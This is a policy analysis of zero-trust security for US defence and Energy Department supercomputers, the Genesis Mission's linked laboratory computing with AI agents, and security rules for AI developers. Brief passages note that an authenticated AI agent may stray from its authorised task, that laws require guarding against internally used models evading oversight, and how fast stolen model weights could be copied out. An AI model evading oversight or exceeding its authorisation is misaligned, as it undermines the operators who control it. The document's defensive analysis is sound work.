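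If the account is accurate, it has a clear parallel on a supercomputer, where management servers configure the nodes and accounts. An intruder who controlled those servers could change the access rules instead of bypassing them.

#### Memorandum 25-003

The department formally required the target level in July 2025 with Directive-Type Memorandum 25-003. The memorandum covers all unclassified and classified systems, including national security systems, as well as the control systems that run equipment such as pumps and power supplies. Classified work therefore does not exempt a supercomputer from the target level.

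The DoW CIO's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025), a set of slides from the zero-trust office, gives a fiscal 2027 deadline for unclassified and Secret systems but lists no date for Top Secret ones.

The memorandum may have lapsed. In May 2026, the Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums* page listed its expiry date as 17 July 2026. The department often extends such documents (one from 2013 was still on the list) and sometimes replaces them with permanent instructions, but it is unclear whether it did either here. The 2027 deadline comes from the 2022 strategy, so it would not automatically lapse with the memorandum.

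### The defense supercomputing programme

The High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) provides supercomputers for the Defense Department's research, testing and engineering. Its centres include one at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio and others in Mississippi run by the Navy and the Army Corps of Engineers.

The Defense Research and Engineering Network (DREN) connects the centres to their users. It reaches more than 200 sites belonging to the department and its contractors, according to the project description for the HPCMP's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Investigation*. In June 2023 the HPCMP completed the network's fourth generation, which provides connections of 1 to 100 gigabits a second. A separate Secret DREN carries classified traffic.

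A private network of this kind could easily become a perimeter, with everyone on it treated as trusted. At login, at least, the programme does not rely on it in that way. All its supercomputers require a Kerberos ticket, and users need a Common Access Card (the military's smart card) or a YubiKey to get one, according to HPCMP's *Getting Started*. With a card, the process works roughly like this:

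1. The user inserts the card and enters a PIN.
2. The card signs a request with a private key that never leaves it.
3. The Kerberos server checks the signature and issues a ticket.
4. The user's SSH program exchanges the ticket for a second one, which works only for the chosen machine.

This login resists phishing. The programme apparently uses the YubiKey as a smart card too, rather than to generate codes that users type. HPCMP tells YubiKey users to install smart-card software, and its *Documentation* page groups the YubiKey guides with those for PKINIT, the Kerberos method that uses such keys.

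The programme is therefore ahead of NERSC, Oak Ridge and Argonne on this requirement, and it shows that supercomputer users can manage without typed codes. It recovers keys simply by having users who no longer need access post them back to a help desk in Ohio. The comparison is not entirely fair to the open-science centres, because the Defense Department already issues smart cards to its own staff and many contractors, while NERSC serves university researchers who mostly have no federal card.

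The programme's other zero-trust work is much harder to judge because no zero-trust plan or assessment for it seems to be public. In an undated notice, the HPCMP reports that it completed an evaluation of the people, processes and technology behind security services on DREN and Secret DREN. That evaluation covers the organisation that defends the networks, which is different from checking a supercomputer against the 91 activities.

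The DoD inspector general examined zero trust more broadly in *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance* (2025) and addressed the audit to the chief information officer, the National Guard Bureau and three bodies that handle finance, legal services and media. None of them runs the supercomputing programme.

### Three activities on two kinds of node

The department does not seem to have publicly explained how the target-level activities apply to supercomputers, so the table is an analysis, not official policy. It lists three activities from the roadmap and what each would probably require.

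| Activity | Login node | Compute node |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic authentication | Users present the card again after a set number of hours | Nothing, if the rule covers only login sessions; automatic account checks, if it also covers jobs |
| Endpoint detection, linked to device checks | A standard agent reports attacks and missing updates | An agent or substitute on every node, with faulty nodes withdrawn from use |
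| Approved binaries and code | Site software comes from approved sources | Researchers' programs need approval, an exception or a narrower reading of the rule |

Periodic authentication is the easiest of the three. A login node can close a session and make the user present the card again, while programs such as tmux keep the work running. On a compute node, the scheduler could check the account every hour, which would confirm that the researcher is still allowed to use the machine, but not that the researcher personally submitted the job.

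The title of the endpoint detection activity includes "C2C", short for Comply-to-Connect, the department's programme for checking devices before admitting them to a network. A login node can meet this requirement much as an office server would. A compute node could go through the check at startup and between jobs, and the scheduler would stop sending it work if it failed. This would avoid interrupting calculations, but an attack during a two-day job might go undetected until the job ended. A continuously running agent would remove that delay but might slow synchronised jobs.

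The rule on approved code is the hardest to apply literally. A centre can keep a list of the compilers and commercial packages it installs, and the HPCMP already publishes a software portfolio. But reviewing every version of a researcher's own program would be unworkable. A defence centre could accept user-written programs, as the NIST overlay does, and limit the damage they can do, for instance by separating users from one another, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory does.

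Containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, are one partial remedy. The HPCMP has guides to two container systems. A centre could require researchers to build on approved base containers without reviewing the code they add. This would make known flaws in common libraries easier to find, though a malicious program could still run inside an approved container.

### How the department adapted its rules for control systems

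The department has already rewritten its zero-trust activities for one class of unusual systems, operational technology (OT). These are computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as water pumps, power grids and building alarms. The DoW CIO's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, published in November 2025, lists separate activities for them.

| | Ordinary IT | Operational technology |
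|---|---|---|
| Target-level activities | 91 | 84 |
| Target-level deadline | End of fiscal 2027 | End of fiscal 2030, provisional |
| Advanced-level activities | 61 | 21 |
| Advanced-level deadline | End of fiscal 2032 | End of fiscal 2033, provisional |

The separate list exists mainly because a security measure can itself cause harm. Randy Resnick of the zero-trust office told a conference that operators can't easily shut down a device that controls water or power just because it is under attack. That would be "a denial of service on yourself", he said, according to DefenseScoop. Control systems also use old equipment and specialised protocols, and routine updates or virus scans may stop them working.

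The target level has only slightly fewer requirements for these systems. Their operators get three more years and requirements that fit their equipment, but they still have to prevent an intruder from moving freely between devices. A supercomputer centre hoping for similar treatment can probably expect more time and better wording, but not a large reduction in its duties.

#### Removing an activity

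Under the guidance, people with authority over a system review each activity with the system's operators and security staff. If an activity does not apply, the assessor documents the decision, reports the justification and removes the activity from that system's target-level requirements. The DoW CIO gives the example of a standalone system that cannot receive a continuous feed of threat information.

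This process is more precise than the waiver clause in the Energy Department's Order 205.1D, because it applies to one activity on one system and requires a reason. However, the same paragraph requires operators to achieve the guidance's outcomes, so it is unclear what they must do about the outcome of an activity they have removed. The sensible interpretation is that they should look for another way to achieve it. The guidance encourages this in places, for example by allowing locked doors and cameras to support digital safeguards, though not to replace them.

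#### No equivalent for supercomputers

Supercomputers do not seem to have their own list. The systems Resnick named for new guidance were operational technology, internet-connected devices, weapons and critical defence infrastructure. The pumps and power controls that keep a supercomputer running fit the definition of operational technology, but the computer does not, because its main purpose is calculation. A centre could therefore have until 2030 to bring its cooling plant to the target level but only until 2027 for the computer.

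The department's existing zero-trust overlays do not fill the gap, because they are organised around zero trust rather than the properties of any one kind of machine. They link the strategy's activities to security controls, and GovCIO Media's *New Zero Trust Overlays Codify DOD Cybersecurity Strategy* reports that many system owners are probably already applying some of those controls. The closest equivalent for supercomputers is the NIST overlay, but it does not refer to the 91 activities.

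There is a good case for a separate list for supercomputers. They share some of the problems that led the department to adapt its rules for control systems, including long runs that staff cannot interrupt without loss and security products designed for other equipment. The case is weaker than it was for control systems, because stopping a simulation wastes time and money but does not cut off a town's water. Login nodes and management servers are also ordinary enough to meet most of the standard requirements, so only the compute nodes, their network and the parallel file system clearly need different ones.

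Without such a list, a centre that cannot complete an activity probably has to ask its authorizing official to accept the remaining risk, as under the older security rules. It is unclear whether this approval also counts as meeting the target level. The removal procedure for operational technology resolves this question for a water plant, but a supercomputer centre could cite that procedure only by analogy.

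### Classified machines at the weapons laboratories

El Capitan is used for military work but falls outside the Defense Department's zero-trust plan, because Memorandum 25-003 applies only to that department's own organisations and the machine belongs to the NNSA. M-22-09 does not cover El Capitan's classified work either.

The Energy Department's Order 205.1D places classified supercomputers under the Committee on National Security Systems but still brings zero trust into the planning for them. The National Nuclear Security Administration has not made public how it applies this to El Capitan.

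#### What isolation can and cannot do

El Capitan differs from an open-science machine mainly in its physical and network isolation. Its users need security clearances, and outsiders cannot connect to its login nodes over the internet, so typed codes are less dangerous there. A thief who captured a Livermore user's open-zone PIN and code on a fake website could not connect to the classified login node, which also requires a different PIN.

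Isolation gives much less protection against someone who is already authorised to enter. Cleared users are normally entitled only to the information their work requires, so a weapons designer at one laboratory should not automatically have access to every project on the machine. File permissions and separation between jobs have to enforce that limit. El Capitan also serves scientists from three laboratories in different states, so it has many users, some of them remote.

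Staff still have to bring software and data onto an isolated machine, either on removable media or through a cross-domain solution, a device that inspects data as it passes between networks of different classification. Either route could carry malicious code. The DoW CIO makes this argument in guidance on isolated control systems, warning that the gap between networks can create "a false sense of security". Installed software, temporary connections and insiders remain possible means of attack. The guidance does not bind the NNSA, but the reasoning applies just as well to a classified supercomputer.

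The laboratories can adopt zero trust and still keep the boundary. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the director of DISA, described a combined approach at a conference in November 2026. Harper reports that a field commander could accept some risk when sharing data locally, but the data would have to pass through a security device before entering SIPRNet, the military's Secret network. Stanton also warned that these environments are hard to operate and that the department must train people to run them.

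#### The June 2026 memorandum

On 12 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 12 (NSPM-12), the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). It rescinds National Security Memorandum 8, which applied the 2021 cybersecurity order to these systems, and the 1990 directive that gave the NSA's director responsibility for them.

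NSPM-12 does not mention zero trust. It also removes the basis for Memorandum 8's rule that an agency's head must approve any exception to multi-factor authentication or encryption. That rule now applies only if the CNSS or another authority has kept it. The laboratories' underlying duties remain in force because they also appear in Order 205.1D.

The CNSS had 90 days, until 10 September 2026, to review its existing policies and decide which requirements related to Memorandum 8 to keep. It then had up to 90 more days, until 9 December 2026, to withdraw or revise those policies. The rules for El Capitan may therefore still be changing.

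The new memorandum makes NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems unless the CNSS decides otherwise. NIST's guidelines previously applied to these systems only with express approval, but the CNSS already drew its security controls from the NIST catalogue, so the change may be smaller in practice than it looks. The clause probably does not make NIST's zero-trust guide or supercomputer overlay binding on El Capitan, because both are guidelines, which NIST distinguishes from mandatory standards. However, the CNSS can issue its own standard to adapt NIST's baselines, and could use it to adopt the overlay for classified supercomputers.

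NSPM-12 also changes who supervises the Energy Department:

- OMB oversees how civilian agencies comply with the rules for national security systems, except for agencies and components in the intelligence community. The NSA can help by collecting measurements and assessing systems directly.
- The CNSS has four members, who represent the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence, OMB and the NSA. The Energy Department is not a member or one of the named sources of advisers, although the committee may add others.
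- The NSA's director can issue emergency directives to an agency head about a system that another organisation operates on the agency's behalf. That would include a laboratory run by a contractor.
- Each agency must update its inventory of national security systems every year, and a working group must settle which civilian systems belong in that category.

OMB's new role does not extend M-22-09 to classified machines, because OMB enforces a different set of rules there. But it could bring El Capitan scrutiny that is independent of the Energy Department. An NSA assessment could test whether the machine's interior is as well protected as its boundary, though the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the results.

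## The Genesis Mission and linked laboratory computing

El Capitan's isolation limits who can try to log in. By contrast, the Energy Department is linking its open-science supercomputers to each other, to commercial clouds and to technology companies' AI models. The links are part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched through Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025 to speed up research with AI.

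Linking laboratory computers weakens a main argument for leaving a supercomputer's interior open. A laboratory could tolerate an open interior partly because its own staff approved each user and its own server checked most logins. On a linked machine, more of the people and programs inside are there because another organisation vouched for them.

### What the platform connects

The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform is to combine laboratory supercomputers, secure clouds, government and private datasets, and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks.

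Much of the platform's infrastructure comes from an older project, the American Science Cloud (AmSC). Lockwood, a supercomputing practitioner, notes that AmSC received $40 million four months before the Genesis Mission began. Lockwood describes it as a layer of shared software over the department's existing machines that has almost nothing to do with commercial clouds. That description fits the core of the project, but *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (Bard, 2026) presents a design that also includes commercial clouds as sites alongside twelve laboratories. AmSC's industry council includes Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

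AmSC's main entrances are:

- a single sign-on service, which accepts logins from participating institutions
- the Integrated Research Infrastructure (IRI) API, through which programs submit jobs and manage files at different sites
- the Model Access Gateway, which passes requests to AI models run by companies or laboratories.

Parts of the platform worked by late 2026. In May, *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) reported that users could submit jobs remotely at NERSC, Oak Ridge and Argonne, but only people from Energy Department laboratories could log in, and staff had to add them to an approved list. The department showed the platform in a video on 22 July, and FedScoop (2026) reported that about 278 teams would gain access. By September, only funded teams with approval to use the gateway had access, according to the American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*. Its *Model Access Gateway*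 listed agentic workflows on the gateway as "planned but not yet active".

The Genesis Mission is gaining participants quickly. Around 15 agencies and 70 consortium members had joined by November (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). By October, eleven companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Companies outnumbered universities and laboratories in the first 278 team awards.

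Commercial clouds now hold some weapons-related data too. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud built with Amazon for Secret and Restricted Data. There is no public sign that it connects to AmSC, and none of the three weapons laboratories was among AmSC's twelve partners in April.

### The order's security duties

| Duty in the order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Operate the platform under applicable rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity | None |
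| Plan how to bring in outside datasets, with "risk-based cybersecurity measures" | 120 days (24 March 2026) |
| Apply "uniform and stringent" data access rules and cybersecurity standards to non-federal collaborators | None |
| Set procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users | None |

The order does not mention zero trust. M-22-09 could still apply through its reference to federal cybersecurity standards, but that would reopen the dispute over how an OMB memorandum binds a contractor.

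The third duty may be the most useful. M-22-09 leaves it unclear whether a university physicist is a partner or a member of the public, but under this order the physicist is plainly a non-federal collaborator. A uniform standard could therefore settle which logins the centres may accept from outside scientists. The department does not seem to have published such a standard.

Other agencies have a lighter duty. The order directs the White House science adviser to develop methods under which agencies that contribute data or equipment "are encouraged" to adopt suitable security measures. An agency could connect a poorly protected database without clearly violating that clause.

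The secretary must also report to the president every year, starting by 24 November 2026. The report must cover the platform's capabilities, users, research results and partnerships with companies, among other subjects. The order does not list security as one of those subjects or require the department to publish the report.

### One job and several identity checks

Software agents have already run jobs on laboratory supercomputers. *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) describes a demonstration from an April hackathon in which a researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to train a small image-recognition model on Argonne's Polaris. The agent wrote the program, authenticated to Argonne's systems, transferred the files, submitted the job and reported the result in under two minutes. In another demonstration, an agent moved a program from Frontier to Polaris and fixed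 six errors without human help.

Now suppose a biologist at Oak Ridge asks an agent to train a model at Argonne on protein data in a commercial cloud. No public demonstration covers this whole route. Under AmSC's design, it would probably work like this:

| Step | Whose check the next organisation accepts |
|---|---|
| 1. The biologist signs in to AmSC through Oak Ridge | AmSC accepts Oak Ridge's check of the biologist |
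| 2. AmSC issues an access token, a temporary digital pass that the agent carries | AmSC relies on the project leader's approval of the biologist as a member |
| 3. The agent finds the dataset and requests it | The cloud company accepts AmSC's check |
| 4. Globus copies the data to Argonne | The cloud company and Argonne accept Globus's check of who requested the transfer |
| 5. The agent submits a job through the IRI API | Argonne accepts AmSC's check, and so indirectly Oak Ridge's |
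| 6. The scheduler starts the job | No outside check; the compute nodes rely on Argonne's scheduler |
| 7. The agent sends the results to a company's AI model for analysis | The company accepts the gateway's check |

Step 5 did not yet work this way in May because each centre still required its own account. ALCF's current instructions also require users to authenticate with Argonne credentials. Corley lists separate accounts as a gap to close and calls a single AmSC token "critical for scale". Bard attributes many of the remaining difficulties to policy and governance rather than technology.

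A single token would spare researchers repeated logins, but if every site accepted it, permission granted at one would extend to the others, contrary to zero trust. AmSC could avoid this by using the shared login only to verify a researcher's identity and having each site issue a separate token limited to one project or job.

The strength of step 1 depends on the user's home institution. In September, AmSC's sign-on service supported identity providers at Argonne, Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge and SLAC, a physics laboratory in California. People at several other laboratories could use a departmental login called OneID. Everyone else had to apply for an AmSC account and choose a password of at least 16 characters. The instructions do not include a second factor, though the system may require one at login. If it does not, the university and company researchers the programme is bringing in would have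 the weakest logins, and a fake login page could capture their passwords regardless of length.

#### What a stolen token can do

Argonne's access tokens last 48 hours, but the software renews them automatically for up to seven days before the user has to log in again. The tokens are stored in a file on the user's computer. A thief who copied that file could probably submit jobs without a password or code until the seven days ran out. NERSC's SSH keys expire after 24 hours, which gives a thief less time.

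NERSC is stricter with programs that submit jobs through its own API. Their credentials expire after 48 hours and work from only two ranges of network addresses, while credentials for less dangerous tasks can last 60 days. The address limit adds an old-fashioned location check to the identity check, which makes a stolen credential harder to use. It may be awkward for an agent that moves between clouds.

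Li and colleagues point out that an AI agent with a verified identity may not be doing its authorised task, even if every token is genuine.

### What the links change inside the machine

Submitting jobs through an API can be safer than logging in over SSH. An API can check a token with every request, whereas an SSH user passes one check and then has an open session. An API can also offer a limited set of actions and record each one. A technical note from Oak Ridge National Laboratory treats both SSH and APIs as policy enforcement points.

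That advantage largely ends once a job starts. Argonne's example uses the API to launch a command shell, a program that runs whatever instructions the user supplies. The API can check who submitted the job, but the job then runs inside the machine like any other.

Linking computers across institutions also gives attackers more ways in. Suppose each institution had a 5 percent chance each year of having a useful account stolen. A machine that accepted logins from one institution would face a 5 percent annual risk from stolen accounts, while one that accepted logins from six would face a risk of about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶) if the thefts were independent. The 5 percent figure is illustrative, and real thefts may not be independent, as the European break-ins of 2020 showed.

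Researchers can add links that no security team planned. In one April demonstration, a team from SLAC submitted chemistry calculations to NERSC's Perlmutter and managed the jobs through Discord, a commercial chat service. Corley does not say whether the chat messages could start or cancel jobs. If they could, control of those jobs depended partly on the security of someone's Discord account.

The new links do little to change the case for leaving MPI messages unencrypted, because the network between compute nodes remains private. But they make it riskier to assume that everyone running a job is harmless, so it becomes more important to separate users from one another, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory does, and to watch for unusual behaviour.

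In the American Science Cloud (AmSC) *Webinar Q&A*, an early set of answers to researchers, the team promised separate enclaves for data of different sensitivity, with access depending on each account's permissions. If a user does not name a site, a "facility coordinator" chooses one automatically. The coordinator would therefore have to check which data each site may hold, or it could send sensitive files to a machine that should not have them.

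### Plans for vetting, identity and logging

The DOE Office of Science's *Safeguards and Security*, its budget justification for fiscal 2027, sets out three relevant plans:

- Personnel security staff would help vet and authenticate people who request access to AmSC.
- The office would improve the system that manages identities, credentials and access.
- It would improve logging and monitoring, and invest more in staff.

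The plans are at an early stage. They include "initial" support for Genesis cybersecurity and "initial implementation" of vetting. The document says the improvements to identity management and logging "will be needed" but gives no schedule for them. A $438,000 increase in the personnel security budget has to cover inflation and higher overheads as well as the vetting. The larger cybersecurity increase also has to pay for reporting under CDM, the government's device-monitoring programme.

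The Office of Science has about 170 cybersecurity professionals for ten laboratories and three federal sites, where more than 94,000 people work or visit as researchers. That is about one professional for every 550 people, not counting new AmSC users who never visit a laboratory.

Even the requested increases had not arrived by late November, when the laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that funding limited the programme's impact, though he was not speaking specifically about security.

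### Ian Lee's criticism

In June 2026, Ian Lee argued in *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* that the department was expanding access faster than it was designing the security to protect it. Lee knows the subject well, having helped write NIST's supercomputer overlay, but works for ShorePoint, a security contractor that could benefit if laboratories bought more security assessments and monitoring.

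Lee supports the Genesis Mission but argues that supercomputer security developed around isolated machines with small groups of vetted users. That describes El Capitan better than Frontier or Perlmutter, which outside scientists already access over the internet. The move to linked computing is therefore less abrupt for the open-science centres than Lee suggests.

Lee calls shared identity across organisations "an almost entirely unsolved problem" in federal supercomputing. The separate accounts that Corley's teams encountered support this view, but "almost entirely" is too strong because NERSC already accepts logins from other laboratories.

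Another concern is that laboratories depend on open-source AI tools and ready-made containers, and a malicious one could run on a federal supercomputer under a legitimate user's account. Agents add to this risk. The agent that moved a program to Polaris also built its own software environment, so it chose or installed components that a person might have checked.

Lee also doubts that the centres could spot a misbehaving user among many new ones, because they lack the necessary records, models of normal behaviour and analysts. The Office of Science's own request for better logging and monitoring partly supports this. But Lee cites no break-in at a laboratory and no measurements, so the article makes a better case that the risk is growing than that an attack is imminent.

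Lee wants security rules designed for large AI workloads instead of office rules "with HPC labels bolted on". The article does not mention the overlay, which was published a month earlier as an attempt to adapt those rules. Lee proposes investing in monitoring, involving security specialists from the start of the design, and making assessments go beyond FISMA checklists. Lee also asks for shared standards, shared incident information, and clear responsibility across the organisations involved.

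The department does not appear to have replied to Lee publicly, but some of its documented measures partly address the criticism. AmSC's leadership office includes a chief information security officer, Ryan Adamson of Oak Ridge, so at least one security specialist is involved in the design. Project leaders must approve each member. The Genesis Mission's model-building consortium has a security and safety team developing agents that look for weaknesses in AI models and help defend them, though this work protects the models more than the supercomputers that run them.

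Responsibility is the least settled of Lee's concerns. According to FedScoop, laboratories and the Office of Science do most of the daily work on Genesis, while the department's chief information officer has a supporting role. The inspector general's concern about that officer's authority over the sites therefore applies here. In the same review, the inspector general urged the department to adopt a comprehensive framework for governing AI, MeriTalk reported in December 2025. The public documents do not establish who would lead the investigation if someone used a stolen Oak Ridge login to damage data at Argonne, or who could order both laboratories to cut the connection.

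## What the laboratory precedent suggests for regulated AI compute

M-22-09 is addressed to federal agencies, so it does not bind a private company that trains AI models in its own data centre. The AI-specific security rules for such companies come from three state laws, a section of the annual defence policy law, and any terms the government writes into contracts and leases. In early December 2026, only California's law had duties in effect for AI developers in general. None of the published provisions below requires zero trust.

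| Rule | Who must follow it | Status | Security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased models |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same group, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, described "in detail" |
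| Illinois's SB 315 | The same group | Starts on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later | The same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence law | Companies that develop, store or host AI for the Defense Department | Enacted, but contractors' duties await a framework and procurement rules | Protection in proportion to risk |
| Leases on Energy Department land | Companies that build data centres there | Developers chosen at two sites in July 2026 | No computer-security standard announced |

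### Three state laws

The state laws focus mainly on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards.

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers must write, publish and obey a "frontier AI framework" that describes their approach to ten subjects, including protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and incorporating national and international standards. The law sets no minimum for either, so a company could describe a full zero-trust design or an ordinary firewall.

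The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same list. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law also gives broad rulemaking power to the state's financial regulator, which has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York therefore looks the most likely of the three states to turn a general duty into specific security rules.

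Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's legislature also considered an audit requirement, but the final act does not include one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

All three laws regulate the developer of a model, not the data centre where it is trained. A company that rents out its data centre has no duties under them unless it also trains a very large model. The reporting rules count unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a spy could copy a model and the developer might not have to report the theft until someone used the model to do harm.

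### Defence procurement

Section 1513 could be much stricter. It directs the defense secretary to write a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The most capable systems must get protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". The definition of covered technology includes weights, source code and training data, so a contractor's duties could extend to the cluster on which it trained the model.

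The section tells the department to draw on NIST's 800 series, which includes both the zero-trust guide and the supercomputer overlay, but it does not mention zero trust itself. The secretary must also weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security benefits, which gives contractors grounds to argue for lighter rules.

None of this will affect contractors until the department finishes the framework and adds it to its procurement rules and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its scheme for checking contractors' security, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Congress set no deadline for the framework but required a progress update in June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* notes that defence provisions that depend on new procurement rules may not take effect for two to four years or longer.

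### Data centres on Energy Department land

The Energy Department has been offering companies land at its own sites for AI data centres. The laboratories' security rules probably do not apply to those data centres, because Order 205.1D's contractor requirements cover government-owned systems that contractors operate, and a private data centre on leased land is not government property.

The published documents contain little about cybersecurity. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) suggested lease terms that would make companies bear costs and liabilities, but raised cybersecurity only in a question about possible challenges. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists "secure" infrastructure among the department's objectives for its Idaho site but reports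 no specific standard.

None of the department's solicitations for the first four sites included a purchase of goods or services, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. But Idaho applicants could offer to supply computing, and a contract for that service could subject them to federal security rules.

The projects are at different stages:

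- **Paducah, Kentucky.** Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, due for completion in 2031. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives no terms for computer security.
- **Savannah River, South Carolina.** The NNSA has chosen Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Any agreement depends on safety and security evaluations, as the Department of Energy's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* makes clear.
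- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee.** Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that the department was not accepting the proposals it had solicited.

If the Savannah River lease is still under negotiation, the department has a chance to write security duties into it.

### How an AI company differs from a laboratory

An open-science laboratory lets thousands of outsiders run their own programs and expects most of them to publish the results. An AI company may use a whole cluster for one training job, run by its own staff, and must keep the resulting model secret. These differences make several zero-trust requirements easier for the company to meet and a few much harder.

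| Requirement | For an AI company | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Easier | It can issue security keys to its employees and refuse anything else |
| Checks on users' devices | Easier | It can require company laptops |
| Separation between users | Easier to arrange, but less useful | There are few strangers to separate, and many employees need the same weights |
| Control of software | Somewhat easier | It can make staff review code before a large run |
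| Encryption between nodes | Easier to buy, expensive to run | It can specify new network cards, but a small slowdown costs a lot on a large cluster |
| Preventing data theft | Harder | One stolen set of files may be worth more than everything else on the machine |
| Public scrutiny | Harder | It has little reason to publish how people log in or what it has left unprotected |

An AI company could cap outgoing data much more tightly than NERSC, whose users need to take terabytes home. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it over a 100-gigabit connection in under three minutes. If the company capped outgoing traffic from the part of its network that holds the model at 10 megabits a second, the theft would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The company would need a separate, closely guarded route for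 sending finished models to the data centres that serve customers.

Insiders are the harder problem. At a laboratory, a researcher's stolen account mostly exposes that researcher's projects. At an AI company, an engineer on the main training run may have a legitimate reason to read the company's most valuable files. The state laws cover insiders by including "internal or external parties" in the clause on weights. They also require developers to address the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight, so the software running on the cluster may also need monitoring.

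Data-centre ownership complicates the comparison. If the company rents its cluster, the data-centre owner's technicians may have physical access to machines whose contents they should never see. A laboratory that owns and runs its own supercomputer faces less of this risk.

### Four laboratory practices as rules for AI sites

#### Duties in contracts

A contract can bind companies that the state laws do not cover, such as the owner of a rented data centre, and it can be far more specific than a statute. It also lets the government punish companies for false promises. During 2025 the Justice Department reached a series of settlements with companies that had accepted cybersecurity clauses without doing the work to comply, according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*.

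Security rules set through government contracts and leases do not bind a company that has neither. A state could close part of that gap by requiring developers to put security clauses in their own agreements with data-centre owners. Contracts are also slow to change. Berkeley Lab's contract did not include the department's zero-trust order until more than six months after OMB's deadline, and the operating period planned in the Idaho solicitation is ten years or more. A security clause could be badly out of date by the end of such a lease.

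The main text of Order 205.1D requires phishing-resistant login, but the attachment that binds contractors omits it. A regulator drafting rules for AI sites should put every requirement in the binding clause itself, state how soon a new edition of a standard takes effect, extend the duties to landlords and cloud providers, and reserve the right to test.

#### An overlay for unusual machines

NIST's supercomputer security overlay is a ready starting point for securing regulated AI compute. Guo and colleagues list training AI models among the uses of the machines it covers, and they cite protecting those models as a reason to secure the machines. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, so California would not need another law to ask a company whether it follows the overlay.

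Copying the overlay unchanged would be a mistake. It starts from the moderate baseline, while Section 1513 calls for something close to national-security protection for the most capable systems. It also allows unencrypted internal traffic, which suits a machine full of publishable research better than one that holds secret model weights. AI companies that helped draft an AI version would have the same conflict of interest as the supercomputer operators who wrote much of this one, though a regulator could hardly write a workable version without them.

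An AI overlay would therefore need a higher baseline and extra controls for weights, including limits on outgoing data and on how many people can read the files. The drafters should publish the measurements that justify each relaxation and the date it expires.

#### Waivers with a name on them

Under the laboratory model, a federal official accepts the risk of leaving a requirement unmet. This is attractive for AI sites because it lets an operator depart from a rule that doesn't fit its equipment and leaves a record of who agreed and why.

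A private company has no federal authorizing official to sign waivers. If one of its own executives signs them, that person has an interest in finishing the training run on time. If the regulator signs them, it needs engineers who can judge the requests, and it shares the blame when something goes wrong. A public list of waivers would also help attackers, which is a fair reason to keep the details secret but not to hide how many there are.

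As a partial substitute, the state laws require a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These disclosures are more public than the Energy Department's waiver repositories, but the requirement only works if the framework is specific enough that weakening a practice would require changing the framework.

Under a sensible compromise, a named executive would sign each waiver and the regulator could still reject it. The rule would have to specify the requirement, the evidence, the substitute safeguard and an expiry date. It should also treat any finding of "not feasible" or "not applicable" as a waiver. Otherwise the most important departures may never be listed as waivers, as could happen at Berkeley Lab.

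#### Outside audit

The best argument for outside audits is that inspectors who scanned and tested systems at Energy Department sites found weaknesses they would not have found by reading a policy document.

The Illinois audit may not include an attempt to break in. Under an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and disclosure section. This check includes a detailed assessment of internal controls, but the bill does not require a break-in attempt. A company with a modest framework could pass by following it.

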